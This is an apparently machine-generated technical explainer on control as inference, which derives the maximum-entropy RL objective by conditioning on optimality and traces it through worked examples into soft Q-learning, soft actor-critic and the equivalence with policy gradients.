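# Control as inference and its hidden objective, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

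## Basic ideas from reinforcement learning and probability

Control as inference treats the choice of actions as a problem in probability. Reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which a system learns to act from numerical rewards, usually aims to collect as much reward as possible on average. Control as inference instead starts with a probability model of how events might unfold, assumes that every step was "optimal", and infers which actions probably brought that about. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that once control is an inference problem, every advance in approximate inference becomes a candidate algorithm for control. Recovering unknown rewards from observed behaviour also becomes another query in the same model.

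Each step of the control-as-inference derivation looks like ordinary probability, and none appears to change the goal. Yet the resulting behaviour maximises expected reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, rather than expected reward alone. This is the objective behind soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) describes it as "slightly different" from the standard objective. The difference is slight in some problems, but in others it changes which action is best. Something in the derivation must be introducing the preference for randomness, and finding it requires some vocabulary from reinforcement learning and probability.

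### Decision processes

A state is the situation an agent faces, and an action is something the agent can do in that state. Suppose an agent stands at a fork. Going left leads to a room with a single action, which gives a reward of 2. Going right leads to a room with ten actions, each of which gives a reward of 0. The move at the fork gives no reward, and the episode ends after the second action. This one-or-ten example is small enough to solve by hand, and the two objectives have different solutions.

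The reward r(s, a) is the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s, such as the 2 in the left-hand room. Control theorists usually call actions controls and use costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. The dynamics p(s′ | s, a) give the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. At the fork, each action always leads to the same state, whereas a robot on ice might try to go left and slide right. If the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process. If the agent can also see which state it is in, the process is fully observed.

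A policy π(a | s) assigns a probability to each action in each state. "Always go left" is a deterministic policy, and "go left with probability 0.7" is a random one. A trajectory τ is the whole sequence of states and actions in one run, and its probability is a product of the agent's choices and the environment's responses:

p(τ) = p(s_1) × ∏ π(a_t | s_t) p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

If an agent goes right with probability 0.3 and then picks uniformly at random from the ten actions, it produces the trajectory "right, then the fourth action" with probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03.

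The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, so any run that goes left has a return of 2. Long problems often include a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, for example, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17 (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). Discounting can also be read as a probability of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at the next step. Levine uses this reading to include discounting in the inference model, by adding to the dynamics a transition into a state where nothing further happens.

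The ordinary objective is the expected total reward:

J(π) = E[ Σ r(s_t, a_t) ]

The agent that goes left with probability 0.7 scores 0.7 × 2 = 1.4.

Two further quantities break this total down by state. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards, and the Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in s first. Both depend on the policy that the agent follows afterwards. Under the best policy, Q is 2 for left and 0 for right, and the fork has value 2. The Bellman equation ties the best achievable value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

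V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The expression in brackets is Q(s, a). For a problem that ends, one can solve the equation backwards from the last step. The left-hand room is worth 2 and the right-hand room is worth 0, the maximum of ten zeros, so the fork is worth 2. Having ten actions on the right instead of one makes no difference, because a maximum does not depend on how many options tie for it. An agent that does not know the dynamics can estimate Q from experience. The standard method is Q-learning, which after each step moves Q(s, a) slightly towards the reward received plus γ times the largest Q-value in the next state.

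### Two properties of the ordinary objective

In a fully observed Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, some deterministic policy is always optimal. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2010), in *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control*, rely on this result for their control problems and search only among deterministic policies. If an agent randomises in some state, the value of that state is a weighted average of Q-values, which cannot exceed the largest of them. Moving all the probability onto the best action therefore never lowers the value, and the same argument applies in every other state. The one-or-ten example has 2 × 1 × 10 = 20 deterministic policies. The ten that go left all receive a reward of 2, and no mixture has a higher expected reward. Under this objective, randomising sometimes leaves the expected reward unchanged, as it does among the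 ten worthless actions on the right, but it never raises it above that of the best deterministic policy.

The condition of full observation is necessary here. Murphy describes an agent in a maze that sees only what is in front of it. The same view of a door could come from many places, and each may call for a different action. If the agent has no memory, choosing actions at random can do better than any deterministic rule. This need for randomness comes from missing information, and the ordinary objective accounts for it without an entropy bonus.

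Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the ordinary objective's ranking of policies unchanged, because it multiplies every policy's expected return by that number. Left is the better choice at the fork whether its reward is 2, 200 or 0.02, as long as the reward for going right is scaled by the same factor. Todorov uses this property in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, where he approximates an ordinary problem by a more tractable one. If the approximation would produce a negative cost, one of his remedies is to scale up all the costs of the ordinary problem, which doesn't change its best policy. The scale of the rewards does matter once an objective adds reward to a quantity with fixed units, such as entropy.

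### Entropy, KL divergence and softmax

Entropy measures how unpredictable a random choice is. For a distribution p over a finite set of outcomes it is

H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

A fair coin has entropy ln 2, about 0.69. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.33, and a coin with two heads has 0. An even choice among ten options has entropy ln 10, about 2.30.

That last number explains the disagreement at the fork. The maximum-entropy objective is expected total reward plus α times the total entropy of the policy's action choices. The control temperature α sets how much reward a unit of entropy is worth. With α = 1, an agent that always goes left scores 2, while one that always goes right and then chooses evenly among the ten zero-reward actions scores about 2.30. If going left gave a reward of 200, the agent that goes right would score far lower.

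KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one distribution q is from another, p:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) ln [ q(x) / p(x) ]

KL(q ‖ p) is zero only when q and p are equal, and it is not symmetric. If q is a fair coin and p is a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9, the divergence is about 0.51, but swapping the two coins gives about 0.37. When p is uniform over n outcomes, KL(q ‖ p) equals ln n − H(q), so for a fixed set of options, maximizing the entropy of q is the same as minimizing its KL divergence from the uniform distribution.

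Todorov uses KL divergence as a cost of control and interprets it in terms of prices. The system behaves randomly by default, and the controller can change the odds by setting a price for each possible next state, then paying or collecting the price of the state that occurs. For example, to make a coin that lands on one side nine times in ten behave like a fair one, the controller pays 1.61 when the rare side comes up and collects 0.59 when the common side does. The average payment is 0.51, which is the KL divergence.

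A KL cost has its own units, so changing the scale of the reward can change which behaviour is best. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) shows this with two hunters on a five-by-five grid that has a hare in each corner and a stag in the middle. A hare is worth 2 to the hunter who reaches it, and the stag is worth 10 if both hunters reach it together. Departures from the hunters' default random walk carry a KL cost, and the calculation divides all the payoffs by λ. The hunters cooperate and take the stag at λ = 0.1, but each goes for a hare at λ = 10. Without the KL cost, dividing every payoff by the same number would have changed nothing, and the stag would have been the better target at both settings.

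Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities by computing exp(score_i / α) for each option i and dividing by the total. For scores of 2 and 0 with α = 1, the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12. Raising α to 10 changes them to about 0.55 and 0.45, and lowering it to 0.1 puts practically all the probability on the first option. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities, but multiplying the scores does. With α = 1, doubling the scores to 4 and 0 gives about 0.98 and 0.02, although the better option is the same.

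### Inference and the evidence lower bound

Inference means reasoning from something observed to something hidden. Suppose a drawer holds two coins, one fair and one with heads on both sides. Someone takes a coin at random, tosses it, and reports heads. The prior is the distribution over which coin was taken, before hearing the report, and is 1/2 for each coin. The likelihood is the probability of the report given each coin, which is 1/2 for the fair coin and 1 for the two-headed one. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives 1/4 for the fair coin and 1/2 for the two-headed one. Their sum, 3/4, is the overall probability of hearing "heads" and is called the evidence. Dividing each product by the evidence gives the posterior, which is 1/3 for the fair coin and 2/3 for the two-headed one.

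In large problems the exact posterior is often too expensive to compute. Variational inference replaces it with a distribution q from some manageable family and adjusts q to bring it close. The usual yardstick is the evidence lower bound. With x for what one observes and z for what is hidden, it reads

ln p(x) ≥ E_q[ ln p(x, z) ] + H(q)

The inequality holds for every q, and the gap between the two sides is KL(q ‖ posterior). Raising the right-hand side therefore moves q closer to the posterior. In the drawer example, the left-hand side is ln 0.75, about −0.29. The bound is −0.69 if q puts all its probability on the two-headed coin and −0.35 if q splits it evenly between the coins, and it reaches −0.29 only when q is the true posterior.

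The bound therefore contains an entropy term even before rewards or actions are introduced, because the aim is to match a whole distribution, and a guess that puts all its probability on the most likely coin matches it badly. In control, Rawlik and colleagues ruled out this spreading of probability. They began with a uniform distribution over actions and searched only among deterministic policies for the one closest to the posterior in KL divergence. This problem turned out to be equivalent to the ordinary objective and just as hard to solve. Allowing random policies made the minimisation tractable, but its solution was no longer, in general, an optimal policy for the original problem. Their result answers part of the puzzle by showing that the probability model alone does not force a preference for randomness, which also depends on which policies are allowed in the search.

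### A short history

In 1960 Rudolf Kalman showed that the mathematics of estimating the hidden state of a linear system also solves the problem of controlling one with a quadratic cost. By the late 1980s, as *What is value* recounts, Cooper was replacing reward with an auxiliary random variable, so that seeking reward became seeking a likely observation. In 2005 Kappen solved a class of noisy control problems with path integrals, a method that *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) traces to quantum mechanics. In 2006 Todorov introduced KL costs, and Toussaint and Storkey recast the search for a policy as maximising a likelihood. Two years later, in *General duality between optimal control and estimation*, Todorov replaced Kalman's correspondence with one that exponentiates costs to turn them into probabilities, and found that only some control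 problems have a counterpart in estimation. In 2010 Ziebart reached closely related mathematics by studying how to learn rewards from behaviour, and Rawlik and colleagues published their reformulation. Levine's 2018 tutorial combined these approaches in a single model and argued that they share the same framework and objective, although their derivations differ.

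## How conditioning on optimality produces an entropy term

Control as inference turns rewards into probabilities by adding an invented variable to each step of the decision process. The optimality variable O_t equals 1 if step t was "optimal" and 0 if it was not, and its probability depends on the reward:

p(O_t = 1 | s_t, a_t) = exp( r(s_t, a_t) / α )

With α = 1, a step with a reward of 0 is optimal with probability 1, and a step with a reward of −3 is optimal with probability 0.05. Nobody observes O_t. We suppose that the step was optimal and reason back from that, as we did from the report of "heads" in the example of the drawer with two coins. The exponential is a modelling assumption, and according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* it is chosen to make the posterior match the entropy-regularised objective.

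A positive reward would give a "probability" above 1. The usual remedy is to subtract a constant from every reward so that none exceeds zero. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) does this and notes that it shifts all values at a given step by the same amount, so comparisons between actions don't change. Levine's alternative is to drop the optimality variable and attach the weight exp(r/α) directly to each state-action pair. Unlike a probability, a weight can exceed 1, so the reward of 2 in the one-or-ten example needs no change.

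The next step is to condition on O_t = 1 at every step. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each trajectory by the likelihood of the evidence. The prior is the product of the dynamics and the action prior, which here gives every available action the same constant weight. The likelihood is a product of exponentials, one per step, and so equals the exponential of the summed rewards. The posterior is

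p(τ | every O_t = 1) = (1/Z) × p(s_1) × ∏ p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) × exp( Σ r(s_t, a_t) / α )

Z is the total weight of all trajectories, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. If the number of steps is fixed, the constant action weights cancel. When every action has a single known result, the dynamics only rule out impossible trajectories, and the posterior probability of each remaining trajectory increases with its total reward, by a factor of e (about 2.72) for every additional α.

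### The minus log π term

The posterior is a distribution over trajectories, but an agent needs a policy. The derivation therefore looks for the policy whose trajectories are closest to the posterior in KL divergence. Let q(τ) be the probability that an agent following policy π produces trajectory τ. The divergence KL(q ‖ posterior) is the average of ln q(τ) minus the log of the posterior, taken over trajectories that the policy produces. The two logarithms are

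ln q(τ) = ln p(s_1) + Σ ln p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) + Σ ln π(a_t | s_t)

ln p(τ | every O_t = 1) = ln p(s_1) + Σ ln p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) + Σ r(s_t, a_t) / α − ln Z

The terms for the initial state and the dynamics are the same in both lines, so they cancel when one line is subtracted from the other. Multiplying what remains by α gives

α KL(q ‖ posterior) = α ln Z − E[ Σ ( r(s_t, a_t) − α ln π(a_t | s_t) ) ]

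Z does not depend on the policy, so minimising the divergence means maximising the expectation on the right. The average of −ln π(a | s) over the actions π selects in state s is, by definition, the entropy of π in that state. The expectation is therefore the expected total reward plus α times the summed entropy of the action choices, which is the maximum-entropy objective. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues, 2026) derives the same objective, up to a constant, by the same steps.

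The entropy comes from −α ln π. This term comes from ln q, the log-probability of the policy's own trajectories, not from the reward. A KL divergence from q to any target contains the average of ln q. Deleting the −α ln π term leaves only expected reward, the ordinary objective.

The order of the two distributions affects the formula. KL(posterior ‖ q) averages ln π over trajectories drawn from the posterior, so the policy's entropy does not appear in it. Blumenthal and colleagues chose KL(q ‖ posterior) because running a policy generates trajectories from q, whereas nobody knows at the outset how to sample from the posterior. When every action has a single known result, however, both orders give the same answer, because some policy matches the posterior exactly and makes both divergences zero. That policy is random because the posterior spreads its probability over many trajectories.

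### The one-or-ten example

The example has eleven possible trajectories. With α = 1, the one that goes left has weight e² = 7.39, and each of the ten that go right has weight e⁰ = 1. The total is 17.39, so going left has posterior probability 42.5% and going right has 57.5%, even though going right earns no reward.

The matching policy goes right with probability 0.575 and then chooses evenly among the ten actions. Its expected reward is 0.85, less than half the guaranteed reward of 2 for going left. The maximum-entropy objective adds 0.68 for the entropy of the choice at the fork and 1.32 for the entropy of the choice in the right-hand room (ln 10 times the 0.575 probability of getting there). The total is 2.86, or ln 17.39, which is higher than the score for always going left or always going right.

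Left is still the single most probable trajectory, at 42.5% against 5.75% for each of the others. Levine notes that when the dynamics are deterministic, finding the most probable trajectory is the same problem as ordinary planning. The worthless actions gain their influence when we calculate the probability of each first move, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the trajectories that begin with that move. Ten tied trajectories add ten times as much to this sum as one would, although their maximum is the same.

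The temperature sets how much reward is needed to outweigh the larger number of options. The probability of going right is

10 / (10 + exp(2/α))

At α = 0.5, the left trajectory has weight e⁴ ≈ 54.6 and the probability of going right falls to 15.5%. The two directions are equally likely when exp(2/α) = 10, or α = 2/ln 10 ≈ 0.87. Above that temperature, going right is the more probable first move, so always taking the policy's most probable action gives a return of zero.

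In *VIREL*, Fellows, Mahajan and colleagues (2018) analyse a general version of this problem, in which one action gives a reward of 1 and another leads to k actions that give none. With discount factor γ, the second action becomes preferable when the temperature exceeds 1/(γ ln k). They conclude that a problem with large regions of low reward needs a comparatively small temperature. The threshold falls slowly as the number of options grows. In the one-or-ten example, replacing the ten worthless actions with a hundred would halve it, from 0.87 to 0.43. These figures depend on giving every action the same weight, since a prior that summed to one within each room would remove the advantage of having more actions.

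### Random outcomes

In the one-or-ten example, each action has only one possible result. When results are random, conditioning on optimality changes the inferred probability of good luck as well as the probabilities of the actions.

Suppose that an action pays +2 or −4 with equal probability, so that its mean reward is −1. Exact inference with α = 1 scores the action by the logarithm of its average weight:

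ln( ½e² + ½e⁻⁴ ) = 1.31

Subtracting 2 from every reward would make the probabilities valid without changing how the actions compare. The outcomes become 0 and −6, with a mean of −3 and a score of −0.69, so the score is still 2.31 above the mean. If the only alternative is an action that pays a certain 1 before the subtraction, exact inference gives the gamble a probability of 57.7%.

The gamble does well because the posterior makes the good outcome almost certain. Given that the agent gambled and that the step was optimal, the probability of the good outcome is 99.75%. Levine interprets the result as the behaviour of an agent that can change the dynamics but incurs a penalty equal to the KL divergence from the true dynamics. At a probability of 99.75%, the gamble has an expected reward of 1.99. Subtracting the divergence from a fair coin, 0.68, gives 1.31. Conditioning on success favours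 trajectories in which chance events went well, even if the agent had no influence over those events. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, call this problem "optimistic inference".

Lowering the temperature α makes the problem worse. For general α the score is α ln E[exp(r/α)], which for this gamble is −0.56 at α = 10, 1.31 at α = 1 and 1.93 at α = 0.1. As α approaches zero, the score approaches the reward of the best possible outcome, however unlikely that outcome is. A low temperature brings the inferred policy close to an ordinary optimal one when the dynamics are deterministic, but when they are random, exact inference gives a policy that treats every gamble as if it will pay off.

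### Fixing the dynamics

Levine solves this by holding the dynamics in the approximating distribution at their true values and letting only the policy vary. The KL calculation already used this restriction, since q(τ) contained the true transition probabilities, which is why the dynamics terms cancelled. Without the restriction, the distribution closest to the posterior is the posterior itself, including its biased coin, and an agent can't produce that distribution by choosing actions.

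In the language of variational inference, the restricted problem maximises an evidence lower bound. The evidence is the probability that every step was optimal, and up to a constant from the action prior,

ln p(every O_t = 1) ≥ E_q[ Σ ( r(s_t, a_t) / α − ln π(a_t | s_t) ) ]

The right-hand side is the maximum-entropy objective divided by α. In the one-or-ten example, both sides equal 2.86 under the best policy. In the choice between the gamble and a certain reward of 1, the left-hand side is 1.86, but no policy raises the right-hand side above 1.13. The policy that reaches 1.13 gambles with probability 11.9%, because the restricted calculation uses the gamble's true mean of −1. The difference of 0.73 measures how far the best achievable behaviour is from the posterior.

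Variational methods usually restrict the approximating distribution q to save computation, and a larger family of distributions would give a better answer. Here the exact posterior takes one line of arithmetic, and moving q closer to it would make the agent behave worse. Levine restricts q because the exact solution can lead to "disastrously bad outcomes" in practice.

Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, note that maximising the likelihood of optimality rewards variance in the return as well as a high mean. An algorithm can avoid this by maximising a lower bound instead, but in their view having to impose such a constraint suggests that "likelihood is not what we actually want to maximize". If it were, a policy that raised the likelihood by increasing the variance of the return would be an improvement.

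Levine's tutorial had already set out the reply that the procedure is a standard form of structured variational inference. It finds the distribution closest to the posterior among those an agent can bring about, and an agent controls its actions but not the dynamics. This is a good reason to fix the dynamics, and it makes the restriction less arbitrary than the word "repair" suggests. However, the reason comes from a fact about control. Nothing in the posterior distinguishes an action, which the agent can choose, from a coin toss, which it can't. The reply therefore justifies the restricted calculation as a way of choosing actions, but it doesn't show that the likelihood was the right target.

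*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) describes the change in similar terms. It studies a method that conditions an agent's existing behaviour on observed success, where Bayes' rule gives the new policy directly. In control as inference, by contrast, fixing the dynamics turns the inference problem into a control problem with a KL penalty, which an algorithm must then solve by dynamic programming or repeated policy improvement.

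Research on recovering rewards from behaviour gives an independent argument for leaving the dynamics out. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) splits a trajectory's entropy into the entropy of the state transitions and the entropy of the action choices. Maximising the total would introduce an unwanted dependence on the environment's randomness, so the primer recommends using only the action part. Like Levine's argument, this one depends on treating the agent's choices differently from chance events.

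### Separating the entropy bonus from the optimism

Exact inference produces both the entropy bonus and the optimism about luck, but from different sources. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) shows that several kinds of inference maximise the same expression except for its entropy terms. Exact inference of the whole posterior, which the paper calls marginal inference, includes the entropy of both the actions and the transitions. Finding the single most probable trajectory includes neither. The paper also defines "planning inference", which includes only the transition entropy. It finds the policy that maximises ln E[exp(λ × total reward)], where λ corresponds to 1/α. This objective does not reward randomness, but it is still optimistic about luck. As λ approaches zero, the optimism disappears and the objective becomes the ordinary one.

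Restricting the search to deterministic policies also removes the entropy bonus, a result that Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2012), in *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference*, carry over from their 2010 paper. Applied to the two examples with α = λ = 1, the four calculations give different behaviour:

| Calculation | Probability of going right in the one-or-ten example | Probability of gambling instead of taking a certain 1 |
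|---|---|---|
| Exact inference of the whole posterior | 57.5% | 57.7% |
| True dynamics, any policy (Levine) | 57.5% | 11.9% |
| Planning inference (Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues) | 0% | 100% |
| True dynamics, deterministic policies (Rawlik and colleagues) | 0% | 0% |

Levine's restriction corrects the optimism but doesn't change the preference for the room with more actions. The remaining 11.9% chance of gambling comes from the entropy bonus, since an agent with the ordinary objective would never take the gamble.

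Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues tested how much the kind of inference matters on 5,000 small artificial decision problems. Each problem had a single all-or-nothing reward at the end, and the amount of randomness varied. In highly random problems, their approximate algorithm for planning inference chose better next actions than the other kinds of inference, including some they computed exactly. In nearly deterministic problems, exactly computing the most probable trajectory worked better than their approximation. The tests measured success at obtaining reward, so they show when the exact posterior is a poor guide to obtaining it, but not whether entropy is useful for anything else.

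Rawlik and colleagues also studied repeating the calculation, using each new policy as the action prior for the next round. With the true dynamics fixed, they prove that the expected cost never rises and converges to the ordinary optimum, provided the first policy gives every action some probability. In the one-or-ten example, the probability of going right falls from 57.5% to 15.5% in the second round and 2.4% in the third. Each round multiplies the weight of the left trajectory by another e², while the ten options on the right count only once, through the original prior. The entropy bonus therefore depends on measuring every policy against the same fixed prior.

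Rawlik and colleagues show that repeating exact inference instead converges to a policy that maximises the optimistic score. In the choice between the gamble and the certain reward, the probability of gambling rises from 57.7% in the first round to 95.7% in the tenth. Repetition removes the preference for randomness in both cases, but it removes the optimism only if the dynamics are fixed.

### The bonus as a result and as a postulate

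Researchers still present the entropy bonus as a product of inference. In their September 2026 review, Blumenthal and colleagues, including Eysenbach, write that it "emerges directly from the inference problem" as the KL penalty for departing from a baseline in which the agent acts uniformly at random. Yet the same part of the review calls maximum entropy a "postulate" of the approach. In physics, Sanov's theorem can justify a maximum-entropy distribution as the most likely one given certain measured averages. The review says that no comparable principle supports the method when someone has simply specified a reward.

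These two statements are compatible because they concern different stages of the argument. The review defines its target as the distribution over trajectories that maximises expected reward divided by α, minus the KL divergence from the random baseline. The entropy bonus follows from this definition by algebra, but the definition already penalises departures from random behaviour, before any policy is fitted to the target. Without that penalty, the target in the one-or-ten example would put all its probability on going left at every temperature, and the policy that matched it would have no entropy.

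## From the soft value equations to soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic

The maximum-entropy objective assigns a single score to a whole policy. To find the best policy, an algorithm has to break the objective down by state, as the Bellman equation does for the ordinary objective. Levine derives this breakdown from the inference model by working backwards from the last step. He computes β(s, a), the probability that the current step and all later ones are optimal given the state and action, and β(s), the same probability given only the state. Inference algorithms pass such probabilities from step to step as "backward messages".

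At the last step, β(s, a) is exp(r/α). With a constant weight of 1 on each action, as in the one-or-ten example, β(s) is the sum of β(s, a) over the actions. At earlier steps, β(s, a) is exp(r/α) times β of the next state. Logarithms turn these products into sums. Writing Q for α ln β(s, a) and V for α ln β(s) gives, when every action has a single known result,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

V(s) = α ln Σ exp( Q(s, a) / α )

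These are the soft Q-value and the soft value. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an action is β(s, a) / β(s), so the policy is a softmax over Q-values:

π(a | s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / α )

In the one-or-ten example with α = 1, the left-hand room has a soft value of 2 and the right-hand room has a soft value of ln 10, or 2.30. The fork has a soft value of ln(e² + 10) = 2.86, and the probability of going right is exp(2.30 − 2.86), or 57.5%. Weighing all eleven trajectories gave the same answer, but the recursion visits each state only once. The soft value of a state with n actions exceeds the largest Q-value by at most α ln n, and by exactly that amount when all n actions have the same Q-value, as they do in the right-hand room.

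When results are random, the backward messages give Q = r + α ln E[exp(V(s′)/α)], which is the optimistic score that favoured the gamble. Holding the dynamics at their true values replaces it with an ordinary average. With a discount factor, the soft Bellman equation is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ V(s′) ]

The formulas for V and π stay the same. To see why, take any policy π in a state where the Q-values are known. Its expected Q-value plus α times its entropy equals

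V(s) − α KL( π ‖ exp((Q − V)/α) )

The softmax policy makes the divergence zero and scores V(s), and every other policy scores less.

These equations define Q in terms of itself, so a problem with no last step to work back from needs another way to solve them. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, prove that repeated substitution solves them. If two sets of Q-values differ by at most ε, their soft values also differ by at most ε, so after discounting by γ the updated Q-values differ by at most γε. Any starting guess therefore converges to the same solution. With γ = 0.99, a hundred rounds cut the largest error to at most 37% of its original size.

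### Soft Q-learning

Repeated substitution requires known dynamics and a manageable number of states. Soft Q-learning, the algorithm in the same 2017 paper, instead trains a neural network to estimate Q from experience. The agent stores each transition (state, action, reward and next state), then draws random batches of them and adjusts the network to bring Q(s, a) closer to the target r + γV(s′). Ordinary Q-learning uses the largest Q-value in the next state in place of V(s′).

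With a short list of actions, the agent can compute the soft value exactly. But a robot's joint torques vary continuously, so the sum over actions becomes an integral that generally can't be computed exactly. Haarnoja and colleagues estimate the soft value by sampling actions from a distribution q, averaging exp(Q/α)/q over the samples, and taking α times the logarithm of the average. They used 50 samples per state. If q were the softmax policy, every sample would give the same ratio, so one sample would be enough. With any other q, the ratios vary, and the logarithm of their average tends to underestimate the soft value.

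Choosing an action is also difficult, because there is no direct way to sample from exp(Q/α) when Q is an arbitrary neural network. The algorithm therefore trains a second network to turn random noise into actions. It uses Stein variational gradient descent, which takes a set of sampled actions and pushes each one towards higher Q-values and away from the others. The second network then learns to produce the shifted actions. The repulsion between actions is proportional to α. Without it, the network would learn to output a single high-value action, much like the earlier deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG).

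Haarnoja and colleagues tested the sampler on a point that starts in the middle of four equally good goals. The trained policy reached all four, while a policy trained with DDPG reached only one. This confirms that the sampler can represent several good options at once, at least in two dimensions.

Other parts of the algorithm do not come from the derivation. The targets use a frozen copy of the network. Most experiments refreshed this copy only every 1,000 steps, because more frequent updates could destabilise training. The agent also added noise to its actions to improve exploration, although its policy was already random.

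### Soft actor-critic

Soft Q-learning estimates the value of the best policy directly, so it depends on how well the second network samples from exp(Q/α). *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) avoids this dependence by estimating the value of the agent's current policy and then improving that policy. The critic network estimates values, and the actor network chooses actions.

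The underlying method alternates between two steps. The first evaluates the current policy, using V(s) = E[Q(s, a) − α ln π(a | s)] in place of the log-sum-exp formula. The second replaces the policy with the member of a chosen family that has the smallest KL divergence from the softmax of Q/α. The old policy belongs to the family, so following the new policy for one step and then returning to the old one does at least as well as following the old one throughout. The same argument applies at each later step, so the new policy is at least as good as the old one. Haarnoja and colleagues prove that, with finite action sets and exact calculations, the alternation converges to the best policy in the family.

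Suppose the agent in the one-or-ten example starts with a policy that always takes the first action in the right-hand room. With α = 1, the critic values that room at 0, and the first policy improvement makes the agent go left with probability 88%. The same improvement makes the policy in the right-hand room uniform, because all ten actions there have equal Q-values. The second evaluation therefore values the room at 2.30, and the next improvement lowers the probability of going left to 42.5%. The policy at the fork shifts toward the room with more actions because the critic counts later entropy as reward.

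Soft actor-critic approximates this procedure by repeating four steps:

1. The agent samples an action from its policy, carries it out, and stores the transition in a replay buffer that holds a million transitions.
2. It draws 256 transitions from the buffer. For each one it samples a new action a′ from its current policy in the next state, and moves Q(s, a) towards r + γ[ Q(s′, a′) − α ln π(a′ | s′) ].
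3. It adjusts the policy to reduce the average of α ln π(a | s) − Q(s, a) in the stored states, again using newly sampled actions. This is the KL divergence from step two of the underlying method, multiplied by α and without a constant.
4. It moves a slowly changing copy of the critic 0.5% of the way towards the current one. This copy supplies Q(s′, a′) for the targets.

The algorithm in the 2018 paper trained an additional network for V and absorbed α into the reward scale. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues, 2026) describes the form without that network as the common one today. Implementations also often tune α automatically.

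The derivation accounts for only some of these components:

| Component | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| −α ln π in the critic's target | Derivation: it is the entropy term of the objective |
| Policy update towards exp(Q/α) | Derivation: it maximises expected Q-value plus α times entropy |
| Gaussian policy | Engineering: its log-probability is easy to compute |
| Replay buffer | Engineering: it lets the agent reuse old experience |
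| Slowly changing copy of the critic | Engineering: it stabilises training |
| Two critics | Engineering: they counteract overestimated values |
| Mean action at evaluation | Engineering: it often gives a higher return |

Haarnoja and colleagues present KL divergence as a convenient choice among several ways to fit the policy. The identity for the soft value gives a stronger reason to use it. Minimising this divergence picks the policy in the family with the highest expected Q-value plus α times entropy, even when the family doesn't contain the softmax policy. But a policy restricted to a Gaussian has a single peak, so it can't represent the four separate directions that soft Q-learning found in the test with four goals.

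The derivation allows a replay buffer because the reward and next state in a stored transition don't depend on which policy chose the action. The current policy enters the target only through the new action a′. The algorithm trains two critics and uses the smaller estimate because the actor is trained to favor actions with high estimated values, including those that a critic overestimates. A single critic was enough to learn to control a simulated humanoid with 21 action dimensions, but two made learning considerably faster.

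In tests on six simulated robots, soft actor-critic performed about as well as earlier methods on the easier tasks and much better on the harder ones. DDPG made no progress on the four-legged "Ant" or either of two humanoids. Soft Q-learning learned every task, but more slowly and with worse final results, even after Haarnoja and colleagues gave it two critics, like soft actor-critic. Both algorithms have the same objective, so the gap between them comes from how they optimize it, and these results don't show that entropy alone explains soft actor-critic's success.

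### The equivalence with policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters of a policy directly, in whichever direction raises its estimated return. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, show that the two approaches can make the same update when the objective includes entropy. Rearranging the formula for the softmax policy gives

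Q(s, a) = V(s) + α ln π(a | s)

A network that outputs Q-values therefore also determines a policy and a value for each state. Substituting this expression into the gradient of soft Q-learning's squared error splits it into two parts:

gradient of the Q-error = −α × (policy gradient with entropy) + (gradient of the error in V)

Reducing the Q-error thus improves the policy and fits a state-value function at the same time, as many policy-gradient methods do. Haarnoja and colleagues derive a similar correspondence in their soft Q-learning paper. *A Short Variational Proof of Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q Learning* (Richemond, 2017) gives a shorter argument from convex duality, which is rigorous for problems with a single decision but heuristic in general.

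The equivalence holds for average gradients, so individual updates can still be noisier under one method than the other. It also requires actions from the current policy, which excludes old actions from a replay buffer. The temperature must be positive, because at zero temperature the soft maximum becomes an ordinary maximum, which doesn't determine the probabilities of the other actions. The result therefore offers at most an analogy for why ordinary Q-learning works.

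The equivalence also depends on how the two parts of the gradient are weighted. The original soft Q-learning loss gives the error in V a weight of 1/α relative to the policy gradient. This is 100 at the usual setting of α = 0.01, whereas Schulman and colleagues normally used 0.5 in their policy-gradient method. A weight of 100 made both methods unstable. After they rescaled the gradients to restore the usual weight, the two methods had almost identical learning curves on most of the Atari games they tested.

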